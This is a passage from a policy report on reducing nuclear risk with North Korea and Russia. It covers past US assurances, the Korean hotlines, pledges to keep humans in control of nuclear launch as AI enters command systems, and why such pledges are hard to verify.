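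The day before the summit, the Nuclear Threat Initiative had suggested several results it could produce. One was "fail-safe" reviews, in which each country would search its own nuclear systems for weaknesses, including those that AI might introduce. These reviews don't require trust or inspectors, and a government that found a dangerous fault would have its own reasons to fix it. The group also suggested better crisis communication links between the United States and China and advance notice of their missile tests.

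Russia may hold up even modest steps. The Nuclear Threat Initiative notes that Moscow has made further work on nuclear risks conditional on a change in American support for Ukraine. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) describes the prospects for agreements on AI and nuclear weapons as slightly better, because concern about AI has already produced some cooperation outside traditional arms control.

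### American assurances to North Korea

The United States has given North Korea written assurances several times, usually in return for steps toward disarmament. Four of the main texts are in the table.

| Text | What the United States said | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed Framework, October 1994 | It would give "formal assurances" against "the threat or use of nuclear weapons" | The deal collapsed in 2002–03, after Washington accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium |
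| Joint communiqué, October 2000 | Neither government "would have hostile intent toward the other" | George W. Bush took office three months later and in 2002 placed North Korea in an "axis of evil" |
| Six-party joint statement, September 2005 | It had "no intention to attack or invade the DPRK with nuclear or conventional weapons" | A dispute over frozen North Korean bank funds stalled the talks, and North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006 |
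| Singapore statement, June 2018 | Trump "committed to provide security guarantees" | The Hanoi summit failed in February 2019, before the two sides had agreed on any guarantees |

The 2005 statement is the most useful of the four texts to a leader who fears decapitation, because it covers conventional attacks. A peacetime strike on Kim's bunker would plainly break it. But it describes only what the United States intended in 2005. None of the four specifically promises to spare North Korea's leaders or commits the United States to anything once a war has begun.

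Each assurance was part of a bargain, so it lost much of its value when the rest of the bargain failed. North Korea helped cause these failures, most clearly by pursuing uranium enrichment while its plutonium reactor was frozen. The United States also undercut its own promises. A Pentagon review that leaked in 2002, eight years after the Agreed Framework, named North Korea among the countries against which the United States might need nuclear weapons.

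In 2018, Trump also suspended some large exercises with South Korea, a step that Kim's forces could observe. Smaller exercises continued, and North Korea complained about them. The suspension did not last, but it shows that Washington can change its exercises quickly when a president wants to.

No past case is a good test of an assurance that isn't tied to disarmament. Washington could promise not to attack North Korea's leaders unless Kim attacked first, and ask for no disarmament in return. That would remove the link to disarmament, which helped to undo the earlier promises, but the next president could still break the promise.

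### Phone lines in Korea

The two Koreas opened their first direct line in 1971 and added one between their leaders' offices in April 2018. North Korea cut the lines in June 2020 to protest leaflets that activists had sent across the border, and blew up a joint liaison office a week later. It began answering calls again in July 2021, stopped after two weeks because of American and South Korean military exercises, resumed in October, and stopped again in April 2023. President Lee Jae Myung said in June 2026 that all channels with the North remained severed, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea says all communication channels with DPRK cut off* (2026).

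The United Nations Command, the American-led force that helps to supervise the 1953 armistice, has its own phone line to the North Korean army at the border village of Panmunjom. North Korea stopped answering it in 2013, and for several years officers read messages across the border through a megaphone. The phone came back into use in 2018. In October 2024, while its army was ignoring South Korean calls, North Korea announced that it had telephoned American forces about its plans to fortify the border, to prevent misjudgement and accidental clashes.

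The 2018 inter-Korean military agreement was meant to make such clashes less likely. Under it, the two Koreas created no-fly zones along the border, stopped live-fire drills nearby and removed some guard posts. The agreement did not cover nuclear weapons, but it reduced the number of aircraft movements near the border that could look like the start of an attack on Kim. South Korean critics said it also made North Korean artillery harder to watch. After North Korea launched a spy satellite in November 2023, Seoul suspended the no-fly clause, and Pyongyang abandoned the agreement the next day. Seoul suspended the rest in June 2024.

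The border became more dangerous in 2026. On 21 September, a mine explosion injured three South Korean soldiers. The Korea Times' *UN chief calls for restoration of inter-Korean communication channels amid DMZ tensions* (2026) reports that a joint investigation by South Korea and the UN Command concluded that North Korea had deliberately planted the mines, which Pyongyang denied.

The UN Command then contacted the North Korean army to arrange talks about the explosion and the exact position of the border. *Seoul's demand for mine apology derailed push for North Korea talks* (Kim 2026) cites sources who said the effort stalled when Seoul publicly demanded an apology. A Korean account of that report, *韓 '지뢰 사과' 요구 이후 유엔사·북한군 회담 무산* (Kim 2026), adds that the meeting would have been the first face-to-face talks between the two militaries since 2019. The UN Command would not comment on whether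 the demand had ended the contacts. If the sources are right, Seoul's demand, though understandable after its soldiers had been hurt, prevented a rare meeting between the two militaries. Nobody has confirmed whether they later tried again to arrange one.

On 23 October, South Korea proposed its own military talks with the North to discuss the border's location and the restoration of military hotlines. Park (2026), in *S. Korea proposes military talks with N. Korea over border conflict issue*, reports that Seoul was willing to include the UN Command. North Korea had ignored a similar offer in November 2025, according to ABC News' *South Korea proposes military talks with North Korea* (2026). The South Korean military counted 50 North Korean crossings of the border line during 2026 and responded with warning shots and broadcasts. If a crossing led to a clash, the lack of a direct phone line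 between the two Koreas would be especially dangerous, because Kim might release prepared launch orders if he thought a larger attack was starting.

### Trump's attempts to reach Kim

Trump and Kim exchanged at least 27 letters in 2018 and 2019. Trump's later attempts to reach Kim by phone and other channels got no reply, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in The New Voice of Ukraine's *Trump's efforts to contact Kim Jong Un are met with silence* (2026). The White House then had people wait outside North Korea's UN mission in Manhattan and hand a letter to a passing diplomat. The diplomat later tossed it, unopened, in front of an American representative at a UN meeting.

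The same report says that the two governments tried at the last minute to arrange a meeting during Trump's trip to Asia in November 2026, but Kim set conditions that Washington could not accept. A Trump administration official denied any such attempt. If the report is accurate, Washington can reach Kim's government when Kim wants contact.

In February 2026, Kim Jong Un said that North Korea and the United States could coexist peacefully if Washington accepted his nuclear programme and would otherwise face "eternal confrontation", according to Kim Hyo-jin's *트럼프, 김정은에 만나자 요청했지만⋯北 조건 내걸어 무산* (2026). In a speech to parliament that March, he again rejected trading disarmament for security guarantees. He presented the American and Israeli war with Iran as proof that only strength protects a state, according to Kapoor's *North Korea's Kim Jong Un doubles down on nuclear program* (2026). He also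 said that his opponents could "choose confrontation or peaceful coexistence".

Kim met Xi in Beijing on 1 December. Three days later, Trump said he would meet Kim "pretty soon", as he had suggested several times before. The Korea Herald's *Trump again hints at possibility of meeting N. Korean leader* (2026) notes that no meeting had yet taken place. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the same week that the president was "not desperate" for one.

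### Why some channels last longer than others

The Moscow–Washington hotline has stayed in place through the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the nuclear alarms of 1983 and the war in Ukraine. Missile launch notices continued after Russia suspended New START. Inspections, the strategic stability dialogue and the inter-Korean lines have been much less durable.

Whether a channel survives probably depends partly on who loses when it closes. Washington and Moscow both want to know when a missile launch is only a test, so stopping the notices would endanger the side that stopped them. South Korea wants its phone lines more than the North does, so Pyongyang can show anger by hanging up and lose little. Inspections are easier to give up because they let foreign officers into military bases, which any government finds awkward during a war. The UN Command phone fits this pattern reasonably well, since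 it connects North Korea's army to the Americans, whose forces it fears most.

No public evidence shows that any of these channels changed how a country planned to launch its weapons. The Soviet Union developed and tested Perimeter after the hotline opened, and it kept preparing to launch on warning. Bush and Gorbachev each chose to reduce the alert levels of their own forces in 1991, and no hotline or notice required them to. North Korea adopted its law on automatic strikes in 2022, when it was answering South Korea's calls.

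That record may understate what the channels did. A hotline call that led a leader to wait ten minutes in a crisis would have been useful even if no launch plan changed, and the public might never hear of it. Governments also keep launch plans secret, so changes to them may go unreported. Still, the Soviet case suggests that a hotline alone will not be enough for the United States to influence what a rival builds.

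### Could risk reduction work without disarmament?

American officials have reportedly considered offering Kim a deal that stops short of disarmament. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, the ideas included a formal end to the Korean War, liaison offices in the two capitals and a statement that would neither recognise North Korea as a nuclear power nor demand that it dismantle its programme. In return, Washington would seek limits on nuclear and missile tests. The White House says its position on denuclearisation has not changed.

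The Cold War offers some encouragement, because Washington and Moscow agreed on the hotline, the 1971 rules on false alarms and the 1988 launch notices without first settling how many weapons each should have. But they treated each other as nuclear powers, and Kim wants the same treatment. Openly recognizing North Korea as a nuclear power could strengthen calls for a South Korean bomb and suggest to other governments that a state can break the rules against nuclear weapons and eventually win acceptance. Washington might accept a statement that avoids the question of North Korea's status, but if Kim insists on explicit recognition, the whole approach could fail.

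Limits on tests would be easy to check, because seismic stations detect nuclear explosions of any significant size and satellites detect missile launches. The limits would slow North Korea's development of more reliable weapons, but they would not reveal whether Kim had arranged for a machine to launch its weapons. They could even make him less sure he could retaliate, if they kept him from improving the missiles most likely to survive an attack. Washington would therefore do better to restrict tests of new multiple warheads than tests of mobile missiles he already has.

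North Korea has been somewhat willing to give notice when it sees a benefit. It informed Japan before several satellite launches in 2023 and 2024, and it telephoned American forces about its border work. Washington could begin by using the UN Command phone to offer advance notice of large exercises and ask for notice of missile tests in return. Kim could accept without discussing disarmament or reopening his lines to Seoul. If he refused, the United States would not have given up anything it needs in a war.

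## What agreements on human control can and cannot secure

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed countries have said publicly that people must stay in charge of nuclear weapons. A shared rule requiring this would demand about as little of the United States as a hotline would. But the existing promises cover different things, outsiders have no good way to check them, and none makes a leader who fears assassination any safer.

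### Who has promised what

In August 2022, the United States, Britain and France jointly committed to "maintain human control and involvement" in every action "critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. They did so at a conference reviewing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1968 agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects this commitment and similar statements. In June 2022, Britain had promised that whatever use it made of AI, "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times".

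American law is narrower. In the defence act for fiscal year 2025, Congress made it US policy that AI should not weaken the rule "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on nuclear use. This policy covers how an order is carried out, but not the information on which the president bases it. Su and colleagues describe a 2023 bill that would have barred federal spending on launching a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system.

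In May 2024, the State Department official Paul Dean urged China and Russia to match the American promise of human control, according to OODA Loop's *US Official Urges China, Russia to declare only humans, not AI, control* (2024). China did so in part that November, when Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". In May 2026, the Trump administration told the next NPT conference that it would keep a human "in the loop" in all cases for "informing and executing the President's decisions". Biden's 2022 nuclear review had made the same commitment for "all actions critical to" those decisions. The 2026 statement omits that phrase, so one person somewhere in the chain might be enough to satisfy it, though the administration may only have been abbreviating.

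Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reported that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", while the Chinese account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (Voice of America, 2026) reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. The sentence from 2024 is therefore still the clearest joint commitment on nuclear weapons that Washington and Beijing have made.

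### Where Russia and North Korea stand

Russia has not joined any of these statements, but in December 2024 it told the United Nations that human control was "an important constraint" on weapons that use AI. It opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, because international law does not define them. The same month, Sergei Karakaev, the missile commander who had confirmed in 2011 that Perimeter was on duty, said that replacing a person in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical". His reason, which could stop applying, was that the AI his forces were introducing for routine work was not yet fully understood.

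Russia went further in its report to the 2026 NPT conference, saying it ensures that "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role" in nuclear matters, under strict oversight by its top military and political leaders. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026) also quotes Russia's description of this approach as "an immutable constant". But Russia chose this wording itself and can interpret it without other states' agreement.

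North Korea had taken no clear official position on AI and nuclear weapons when Su and colleagues reviewed the subject in October 2025, and the Arms Control Association's July 2026 list includes no North Korean statement. Its UN votes are the main evidence of its position. In a 2024 committee vote, only North Korea and Russia opposed a broad resolution on military AI, according to the United Nations. The United States supported that resolution but opposed its successor in 2025, objecting that it could lead to a "global governance regime" for AI (Klare 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*).

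A second resolution in 2025, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, dealt specifically with nuclear command. Austria, Mexico, Kazakhstan and three other countries drafted it, and the UN General Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Its first paragraph demands "human control and oversight" over all nuclear command systems, with or without AI. Its second urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies confirming that systems containing AI "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". The resolution is not legally binding.

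No nuclear-armed state voted for the resolution. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France, Russia, Israel and North Korea voted against it, while China, India and Pakistan abstained. Russia said the nuclear powers should discuss the matter among themselves first. The three Western powers complained that the text ignored the possible benefits of AI in nuclear command, and China gave a similar reason. Pakistan thought the resolution covered too few of the risks and overlooked differences in how nuclear states run their command systems and what they disclose.

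North Korea's vote against the resolution reveals little about Kim's plans, because Washington, London and Paris also opposed it after making much the same promise themselves. The resolution's second paragraph may not apply to North Korea, since it refers to "nuclear-weapon States", which the NPT defines as only the five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967.

### What counts as human control

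The Arms Control Association distinguishes a person "in the loop", whose approval a weapon needs before it attacks, from a person "on the loop", who can only stop it. The original plan for Perimeter put a person on the loop, because the command rockets would fly unless the leader cancelled them in time. A promise to keep someone in the loop would rule out that design, which a promise of "oversight" might allow.

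The table gives a reading of how the main texts would apply to three arrangements.

| Text | A leader approves a launch on the basis of AI warnings and advice | Officers fire on authority given in advance | A simple rule-based machine fires by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| American, British and French paper, 2022 | Allowed if people are involved in preparing the information | Allowed | Forbidden |
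| US law, fiscal year 2025 | Allowed | Not addressed | Not addressed, unless it uses AI |
| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden, unless switching it on counts as the decision |
| UN resolution, 2025 | Allowed with human oversight | Allowed | Forbidden by the first paragraph |
| Russian report, 2026 | Allowed if human judgement is "decisive" | Allowed if top leaders oversee it | Unclear |

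The first arrangement is the most likely to arise gradually. US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, told Congress in March 2026 that AI was now "integral" to its mission, according to Kimball. If software finds the missiles on the radar, estimates the time left and offers the president three options, the president still decides, but may have little basis for disagreeing with the software. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* argues that it is unclear what human control means once leaders depend on such assessments or have no time to work without them. The 2022 paper at least covers "informing" a decision, which the Biden–Xi statement does not.

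None of these texts prohibits pre-delegation, and that suits the countries that wrote them. Each British prime minister writes sealed letters telling submarine commanders what to do if an attack destroys the government. A rule that only a head of government may order a launch would prohibit this practice, and perhaps the arrangement in Article 89 of North Korea's constitution, even if no machine were involved.

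The last column matters most for Russia and North Korea. Mennesson and Harjani use "AI" only for machine-learning systems, not rule-based ones. Their definition excludes a system that fires missiles when seismic readings and lost radio links meet fixed conditions, which is the kind Soviet engineers designed. A pledge about AI could therefore fail to cover such a system.

Another loophole is that a government with a fully automatic system could say its leader decided to use nuclear weapons when switching the system on. A rule could close this loophole by requiring that the decision be made after the attack has begun, by someone with the authority to refuse. Perimeter would meet this requirement if the officers in the bunker are free to hold back, as Hoffman's account suggests, but not if they merely carry out mechanical steps, as Blair says. The prepared order that 38 North suggested Kim might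 use would probably fail too, since the officials who pass it on are not supposed to reconsider it. Such a rule would be better than any of the existing texts, but its strictness would also make it harder to get states to sign.

### Why inspection would be so hard

Human control over launch is harder for inspectors to verify than the number of silos, which are large and fixed. The difference between a bunker where officers must act to launch and one where equipment does it for them could be a single switch or a few lines of code. A government could show inspectors one version of the software and install another the next day. If the software used machine learning, inspectors could not tell even from the complete code how it would respond to an attack unlike those it was trained on.

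The states most likely to automate nuclear launch are among the least able to prove that they have not, because a state that fears decapitation also has a good reason to keep inspectors out. To confirm that people control the launch, inspectors would have to learn who those people are, where they work and how orders reach them, and an attacker would want the same information. Russia might survive such a disclosure because it has many command posts and missiles, but for Kim it could be disastrous.

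For these reasons, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) suggests that governments manage the risks partly through limits they impose on themselves. Such limits do not require inspectors, but other countries must then judge them from indirect evidence.

### What governments could show instead

A published doctrine or law is the easiest evidence to provide. An American ban on spending for automated launch, like the one proposed in 2023, would be stronger evidence than the present statement of policy, because officials who broke it would risk trouble with Congress and the courts. A North Korean law would bind Kim much less. Still, he chose to publish the word "automatically" in 2022, and if he replaced it with a rule requiring named officers to decide, his commanders would at least know what he expected of them.

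Exercises provide somewhat better evidence because they show people doing the work. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose American analysts think there is a 20% chance that Perimeter can fire without its officers, and Russia lets them watch a drill in which the officers receive the signal and decide what to do. If a country whose system always needs officers would stage such a drill 90% of the time, and a country with a hidden automatic mode would do so 60% of the time, the analysts should lower their estimate to about 14%. A drill like this can never prove very much, because a country can easily stage it with the automatic mode switched off.

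Experts from the two sides could ask each other questions that a published text leaves open, such as whether Perimeter's officers may refuse to launch. Su and colleagues suggest that nuclear-armed states identify which features of AI systems each finds destabilising, then examine how those features might affect particular parts of nuclear command. Kimball wants governments to report regularly to a standing group of government experts. Neither proposal requires visits to command bunkers. But as of July 2026, the Arms Control Association knew of no active discussions among the major nuclear powers on how to put human control into practice.

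Fail-safe reviews, in which a country checks its own nuclear systems for dangerous faults, could also provide some evidence. The United States conducted one in 2022, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative wants new ones to cover AI in intelligence and targeting as well as in command systems. A government could announce who did the review and what kinds of fault they looked for while keeping the findings secret.

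Such an announcement would not show that an automated system does not exist. Reviewers might also make such a system safer to run, which, like launch notices, would make automation more attractive. But that is a weak reason to leave dangerous faults in place, and a review that examined automation closely might well persuade a government to drop it, as Soviet generals apparently did in the 1980s.

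Physical separation may be the most useful safeguard for a state to describe to an adversary. Kimball proposes "firebreaks", barriers in command systems that block any step toward nuclear use unless a person approves it. For example, warning software would have no physical connection to the equipment that launches missiles. Engineers can confirm that no cable connects the two far more easily than they can predict what a large program will do. A state could publish this principle without revealing where its cables run.

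### The precedent of warhead locks

The United States has shared this kind of safety idea before. In the early 1960s, it began fitting nuclear weapons with permissive action links, locks that prevent a weapon from being armed without the right code. American officials publicly described the idea in 1962, partly because they hoped the Soviet Union would adopt something similar. Su and colleagues point to the locks as a model for cooperation on AI.

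The United States could be open about its locks because Americans would be safer if a rogue Soviet officer could not fire a missile. The Soviet Union could build its own locks without giving Americans access to them. Neither government had to trust the other or verify anything. The same approach could work for methods of testing whether warning software can trigger a launch by mistake.

Locks might also make a machine less necessary. If Kim is afraid to give generals nuclear weapons that they could fire on their own, he could give them locked weapons and release the codes only in an emergency, which would reduce the risk of a coup or a rogue launch. But someone or something must still release the codes if Kim dies suddenly. Private American help to North Korea's nuclear forces would also cause an outcry in Seoul and look very much like acceptance of the arsenal. Publishing the general method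 for locking weapons would avoid most of that problem.

### Does a pledge leave the fear untouched?

Kim worries that an American president will deliberately decide to kill him, and has little reason to worry that an American computer will attack him by mistake. An American promise that humans will make every nuclear decision does not reduce the danger of a deliberate attack, which would probably use conventional missiles that the promise does not cover. In the worked example, the pledge does not change H or M, so the leader still gains 0.6 points from automation and loses 0.2.

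Defenders of a pledge to keep people in charge can answer that a leader who breaks it loses some standing and may face objections from friendly governments. Like the penalties that Schwartz and Horowitz propose, these consequences might stop a leader who trusts American restraint but wants leverage, though they would hardly affect one who expects to be attacked. A leader who automated in secret would also avoid them until someone found out. A pledge is therefore likely to be better at preventing blackmail than at preventing a hidden retaliation system like the one the Soviet Union tested in 1984.

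A pledge could also help restraint last. Suppose American restraint has brought H down to 0.5%, and a new president's threats then push it up to 0.75%. Automation would now reduce risk by 0.35 points but add 0.2 points of accident risk, a net gain of 0.15. If the leader considers breaking the pledge as bad as 0.2 points of added risk, that outweighs the gain, and people stay in charge until relations improve. Officials who distrust the machine could also cite the pledge's public text.

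The second reply is that talks on human control can lead to talks on the reasons for automating. An analysis published by the John Quincy Adams Society (2025) describes the principle as a "modest but significant entry point" to wider arms control between the United States and China. The record so far is not encouraging. In the two years after Biden and Xi's statement, neither government announced any detailed work on what it meant, and the 2026 NPT conference ended without agreement. If the nuclear dialogue that the three leaders promised in Shenzhen begins, it could take up the subject.

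### Proposals for a treaty ban

Su and colleagues suggest an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems as an early and achievable goal, since no such system is thought to be in operation. They add that the ban might have to cover every platform able to carry both nuclear and conventional weapons, so a state could not escape it by calling a nuclear drone conventional. Arms Control Today's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) also calls for a formal commitment to human control, ideally a binding one.

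A ban would have to specify whether "autonomous" refers to the decision to launch or to how the weapon travels to its target. Russia's nuclear torpedo is meant to travel long distances without a crew, but a person could still order its launch. If the treaty covered how weapons travel, Russia would have to give up a weapon it built to get around American missile defences and would want a great deal in return. A ban that covered only automated launch decisions would be easier to accept but much harder to verify.

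Negotiations on other autonomous weapons suggest that a treaty is a long way off. UN talks in November 2026 produced a commitment to develop regulations by 2028, according to Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that opposition from countries including the United States and Russia weakened the agreement and left open whether any rules would be binding. Su and colleagues write that officials from some non-nuclear states feared that a promise of human control would make human use of nuclear weapons seem legitimate, and that the United States left the principle out of a 2023 declaration on military AI while seeking those states' support.

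### What a weaker state would want in return

What Russia would want in return depends on what the agreement forbids. If Perimeter's officers do make the final decision to launch, Russia could promise human control over launches without changing anything. It might accept an equal role in drafting the text as sufficient, since its stated objection to the UN resolution was that the nuclear powers had not discussed the matter first. If the agreement required dismantling Perimeter, Russia would probably ask for limits on interceptors or on attacks against its command posts.

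In the worked example, a leader who gets no American restraint gives up a net gain of 0.4 points by forgoing automation, and would want at least that much safety in exchange. A leader who already believes in American restraint would lose by automating, and so gives up nothing by signing a pledge not to. Washington should therefore expect a frightened state to refuse a pledge offered without American restraint, or to sign it and cheat. Once restraint has removed most of the fear, the state gives up little by signing, and the pledge is more likely to last.

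Kim would probably want recognition as well. A treaty signed by "the nuclear-armed states" would give him some of the status that Washington has always refused him, even if he conceded nothing else. Separate declarations would avoid this, because Kim could announce that North Korean officers, never machines, will decide on any launch without the United States having to take a position on his arsenal.

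In the natural exchange, Kim would promise to leave the launch decision to people, and the allies would promise not to try to kill those people first. Without the second promise, a weaker state that agreed to human control would have to rely on the very leaders and officers its enemy plans to attack. The allies could also promise not to use cyberattacks or drones against nuclear command posts. Two agreements that Su and colleagues mention offer some precedent, the 1972 accord on incidents at sea and the 1989 accord on dangerous military activities. In both, Washington and Moscow accepted rules about how their forces behaved without giving up the forces themselves.

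Kim could see whether South Korea and the United States had stopped their decapitation exercises, but they could not see inside his command system to check that he had kept his side of the bargain. They could limit the risk by offering only steps they can easily reverse, such as changes to exercises. Russia would also ask for protection against Ukraine, whose drones have already damaged its early-warning radars and strategic bombers. The United States cannot promise that on Ukraine's behalf, and Ukraine has little reason to promise it while Russia is still attacking.

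## What the United States and its allies say they would trade

The United States cannot make promises for South Korea, Japan or Ukraine, and Congress restricts what it can promise for itself. No government has offered to give up damage limitation to keep people in charge of Russian or North Korean nuclear launches. But the Pentagon is reconsidering how much damage limitation it needs, and South Korea has offered North Korea reassurance on almost everything except its own missiles.

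### American strategy

The Department of War's *2026 National Defense Strategy*, released on 23 January 2026, puts defence of the American homeland first. CSIS's *The 2026 National Defense Strategy by the Numbers* explains that the strategy leaves Russia mainly to the Europeans and treats North Korea mainly as a threat to South Korea and Japan. Washington would concentrate on the North Korean missiles that can reach the United States. Protection against those missiles is what Washington values most and what Kim fears most, because he relies on them to keep the Americans out of a war.

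The strategy has only a few sentences on nuclear weapons, as the National Institute for Public Policy (2026) complains. In them, the United States promises a modern arsenal and "escalation management", and says the country will never be "left vulnerable to nuclear blackmail". They do not mention counterforce. The Center for Global Security Research (2026), part of an American nuclear weapons laboratory, says that damage limitation still has a role in American strategy and that the United States keeps forces for it.

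That role may shrink. *Pentagon Review to Assess Strategic Numbers* (Liang, 2026) reported in April that the Pentagon is conducting a "nuclear strategy review" instead of the usual public review of nuclear policy. In August, NBC News reported that the review would put less emphasis on damage limitation and more on tactical weapons, which have shorter ranges and usually smaller yields. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, did not directly confirm this, but *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (Liang, 2026) quotes him as saying of the United States and China that "nobody's going to be in a position where they can absolutely dominate". American governments have traditionally refused to concede this to Beijing.

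Colby made no such admission about North Korea. Panda told Breaking Defense (*Pentagon wants ‘expanding options’ for nuclear weapons, officials say*, 2026) that Washington was putting off the problem of limiting damage from Russia and China at the same time, but he did not expect it to give up the ability to limit damage from either one. The United States needs far fewer weapons to attack North Korea's arsenal than Russia's or China's, so even a large shift in policy toward those two countries might change nothing for Kim.

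The Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026) urges the Pentagon to drop the damage limitation requirement, arguing that it has driven up American and Russian warhead numbers for decades and gives rivals a reason to launch early in a crisis. Supporters of a larger arsenal reply that a threat to use a tactical weapon is credible only if the United States would also win at the next level of escalation, because an enemy who expects to lose an all-out exchange should hesitate to respond to a small strike. But Russia could still destroy American cities after an American strike.

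More tactical weapons could offset some of the reassurance. Admiral Richard Correll, who heads US Strategic Command, told reporters that more types of launchers would create "ambiguity" about what the United States had in a region. He expects this ambiguity to deter nuclear use. But a North Korean officer who cannot tell a conventional missile from a nuclear one has to assume that both are nuclear. Colby himself fears that one side in a regional war could mistake a military move for preparation for a total attack, according to *Pentagon official warns of regional nuclear war* in The Morung Express.

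### What Congress would allow

*Strategic Deterrence*, a House Armed Services Committee summary of the 2026 defence bill, lists a ban on cutting the land-based missile force below 400 missiles or lowering its alert status. Congress has passed similar bans for years. Such a ban rules out Blair and colleagues' proposal to scrap the silo-based missiles, and it could complicate the delayed launch orders that Perkovich and Vaddi recommend.

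Congress has also moved toward larger forces. It has paid to reopen submarine missile tubes that the Navy had closed to comply with New START, and told the Pentagon to plan for more warheads on Minuteman III missiles. The 2026 defence act, which Trump signed in December 2025, brings national missile defence policy into line with Golden Dome's goals, according to the House Armed Services Committee's *Strengthening Strategic Deterrence, Missile Defense, & National Defense Space Capabilities*. Under a 1961 law, a president can commit the country to significant arms limits only through a treaty, which needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, or an act of Congress.

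Target lists are easier to change. A president could remove enemy leaders from the nuclear plans without a vote in Congress, though the administration must send Congress a summary of new guidance on nuclear use 60 days before it takes effect. Colby has said that the current review will stay secret, so Kim and Putin might never learn of such a change, in which case it would not calm them.

### Trump's remarks about cutting the arsenal

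Trump has spoken about much deeper cuts than anyone at the Pentagon has proposed. On 15 October 2026 he told Newsmax, "I'd love to denuclearize if possible", and said he was discussing it with Russia and China (Reuters, *Trump says he is talking to Russia and China about denuclearization*, 2026). In August, a Russian foreign ministry official had told the newspaper Kommersant that Moscow and Washington were not in contact about nuclear arms control (Arms Control Association, 2026). Trump may have been referring to the meeting of five nuclear powers in New York the week before his interview, or to a private conversation.

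On 19 November, the day of the Shenzhen summit, he told Fox News that China had asked whether the United States would cut 2,000 weapons if China stopped its build-up. According to the Arms Control Association, he said, "You only need about ten, if you really want to know the truth," but called deep cuts "a hard thing" for him to do.

With only ten nuclear weapons, the United States could still threaten ten cities, which Glaser and Fetter treat as the low end of unacceptable damage, but it would lose nuclear counterforce because it could not destroy Russia's nuclear forces or even North Korea's. Cutting 2,000 warheads from the American stockpile of about 3,700 would leave about 1,700, or between 17 and 28 for each North Korean weapon, and would not end nuclear counterforce. Kim would have little reason to feel safer, especially as he also fears conventional missiles.

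These were remarks in interviews, and no public order or negotiating proposal has followed. His administration's current policy is to add tactical weapons and keep the option of deploying more strategic warheads. Still, a president who doubts that large numbers matter might accept limits that his officials would not suggest.

### South Korea

President Lee Jae Myung has offered more in words than in changes to his forces. In August 2025 he said that South Korea respected the North's political system, would not seek to absorb it and had no intention of hostile acts. That is close to a promise not to overthrow Kim, though Lee did not say what would happen if the North attacked. South Korea and the United States also postponed about half of the field drills planned for that month's large exercise, officially because of the heat. Lee has proposed freezing, then reducing and finally dismantling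 the North's nuclear programme. He has also taken conciliatory steps along the border and offered peace talks.

His government has kept Kill Chain, KMPR and the missiles behind them, and American policy gives it more reason to do so. The Pentagon's 2026 strategy describes South Korea as "capable of taking primary responsibility for deterring North Korea", with more limited American support, according to Axios' *Eight takeaways from the Pentagon's Donroe-inspired defense strategy* (2026). A country that has to deter a nuclear neighbour with conventional weapons will rely more on its ability to strike missiles and leaders. Washington will also find it harder to ask Seoul for restraint while doing less itself.

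Washington worries that South Korea might otherwise build its own nuclear weapons. In a Chicago Council on Global Affairs survey from December 2021, 71% of South Koreans supported doing so. When asked to choose, 67% preferred their own arsenal and only 9% preferred American nuclear weapons based in the country. The Asan Institute, a think tank in Seoul, found 76% support for a South Korean arsenal in March 2025.

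Support for a South Korean bomb depends on how the question is worded and who is asked. In a 2023 survey by the government-funded Korea Institute for National Unification, about 60% supported one, but support fell below 40% when the question mentioned consequences such as sanctions. The Chicago Council found that such warnings swayed supporters less. In a survey of South Korean experts and officials that CSIS published in 2024, only 34% were in favour. The polls show that a future government could find public backing for an independent arsenal, but Lee rejects one, so they don't show that a programme is coming.

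Some South Koreans want a middle course. Han argued in July 2026 that the alliance needs "integrated nuclear sharing", along with better technology and continued diplomacy. Under NATO's version of nuclear sharing, the United States stores bombs in several European countries, whose own pilots would deliver them if the American president approved. Han thinks North Korea's arsenal is no longer only for protecting the regime. The North now practises tactical nuclear strikes on South Korean airbases, ports and command posts, and he thinks China's tolerance and a treaty with Russia have made it bolder.

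Nuclear sharing might persuade officials in Seoul that they do not need their own bomb, though the 9% figure suggests that much of the public would see American weapons as a poor substitute. Sharing would also put nuclear weapons within minutes of Pyongyang, much as the Pershing II seemed to put them within minutes of Moscow. Kim might respond by releasing launch orders earlier in a crisis.

American restraint could push Seoul toward its own arsenal by making American protection less believable. Austin Long, who with Green defended damage limitation against Glaser and Fetter, told a Cato Institute audience that American nuclear forces help prevent proliferation because they support promises to allies. South Koreans would have more reason to doubt those promises if keeping them exposed more American cities to North Korean missiles. A pledge not to strike Kim first would not expose more cities,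 so it should alarm Seoul less.

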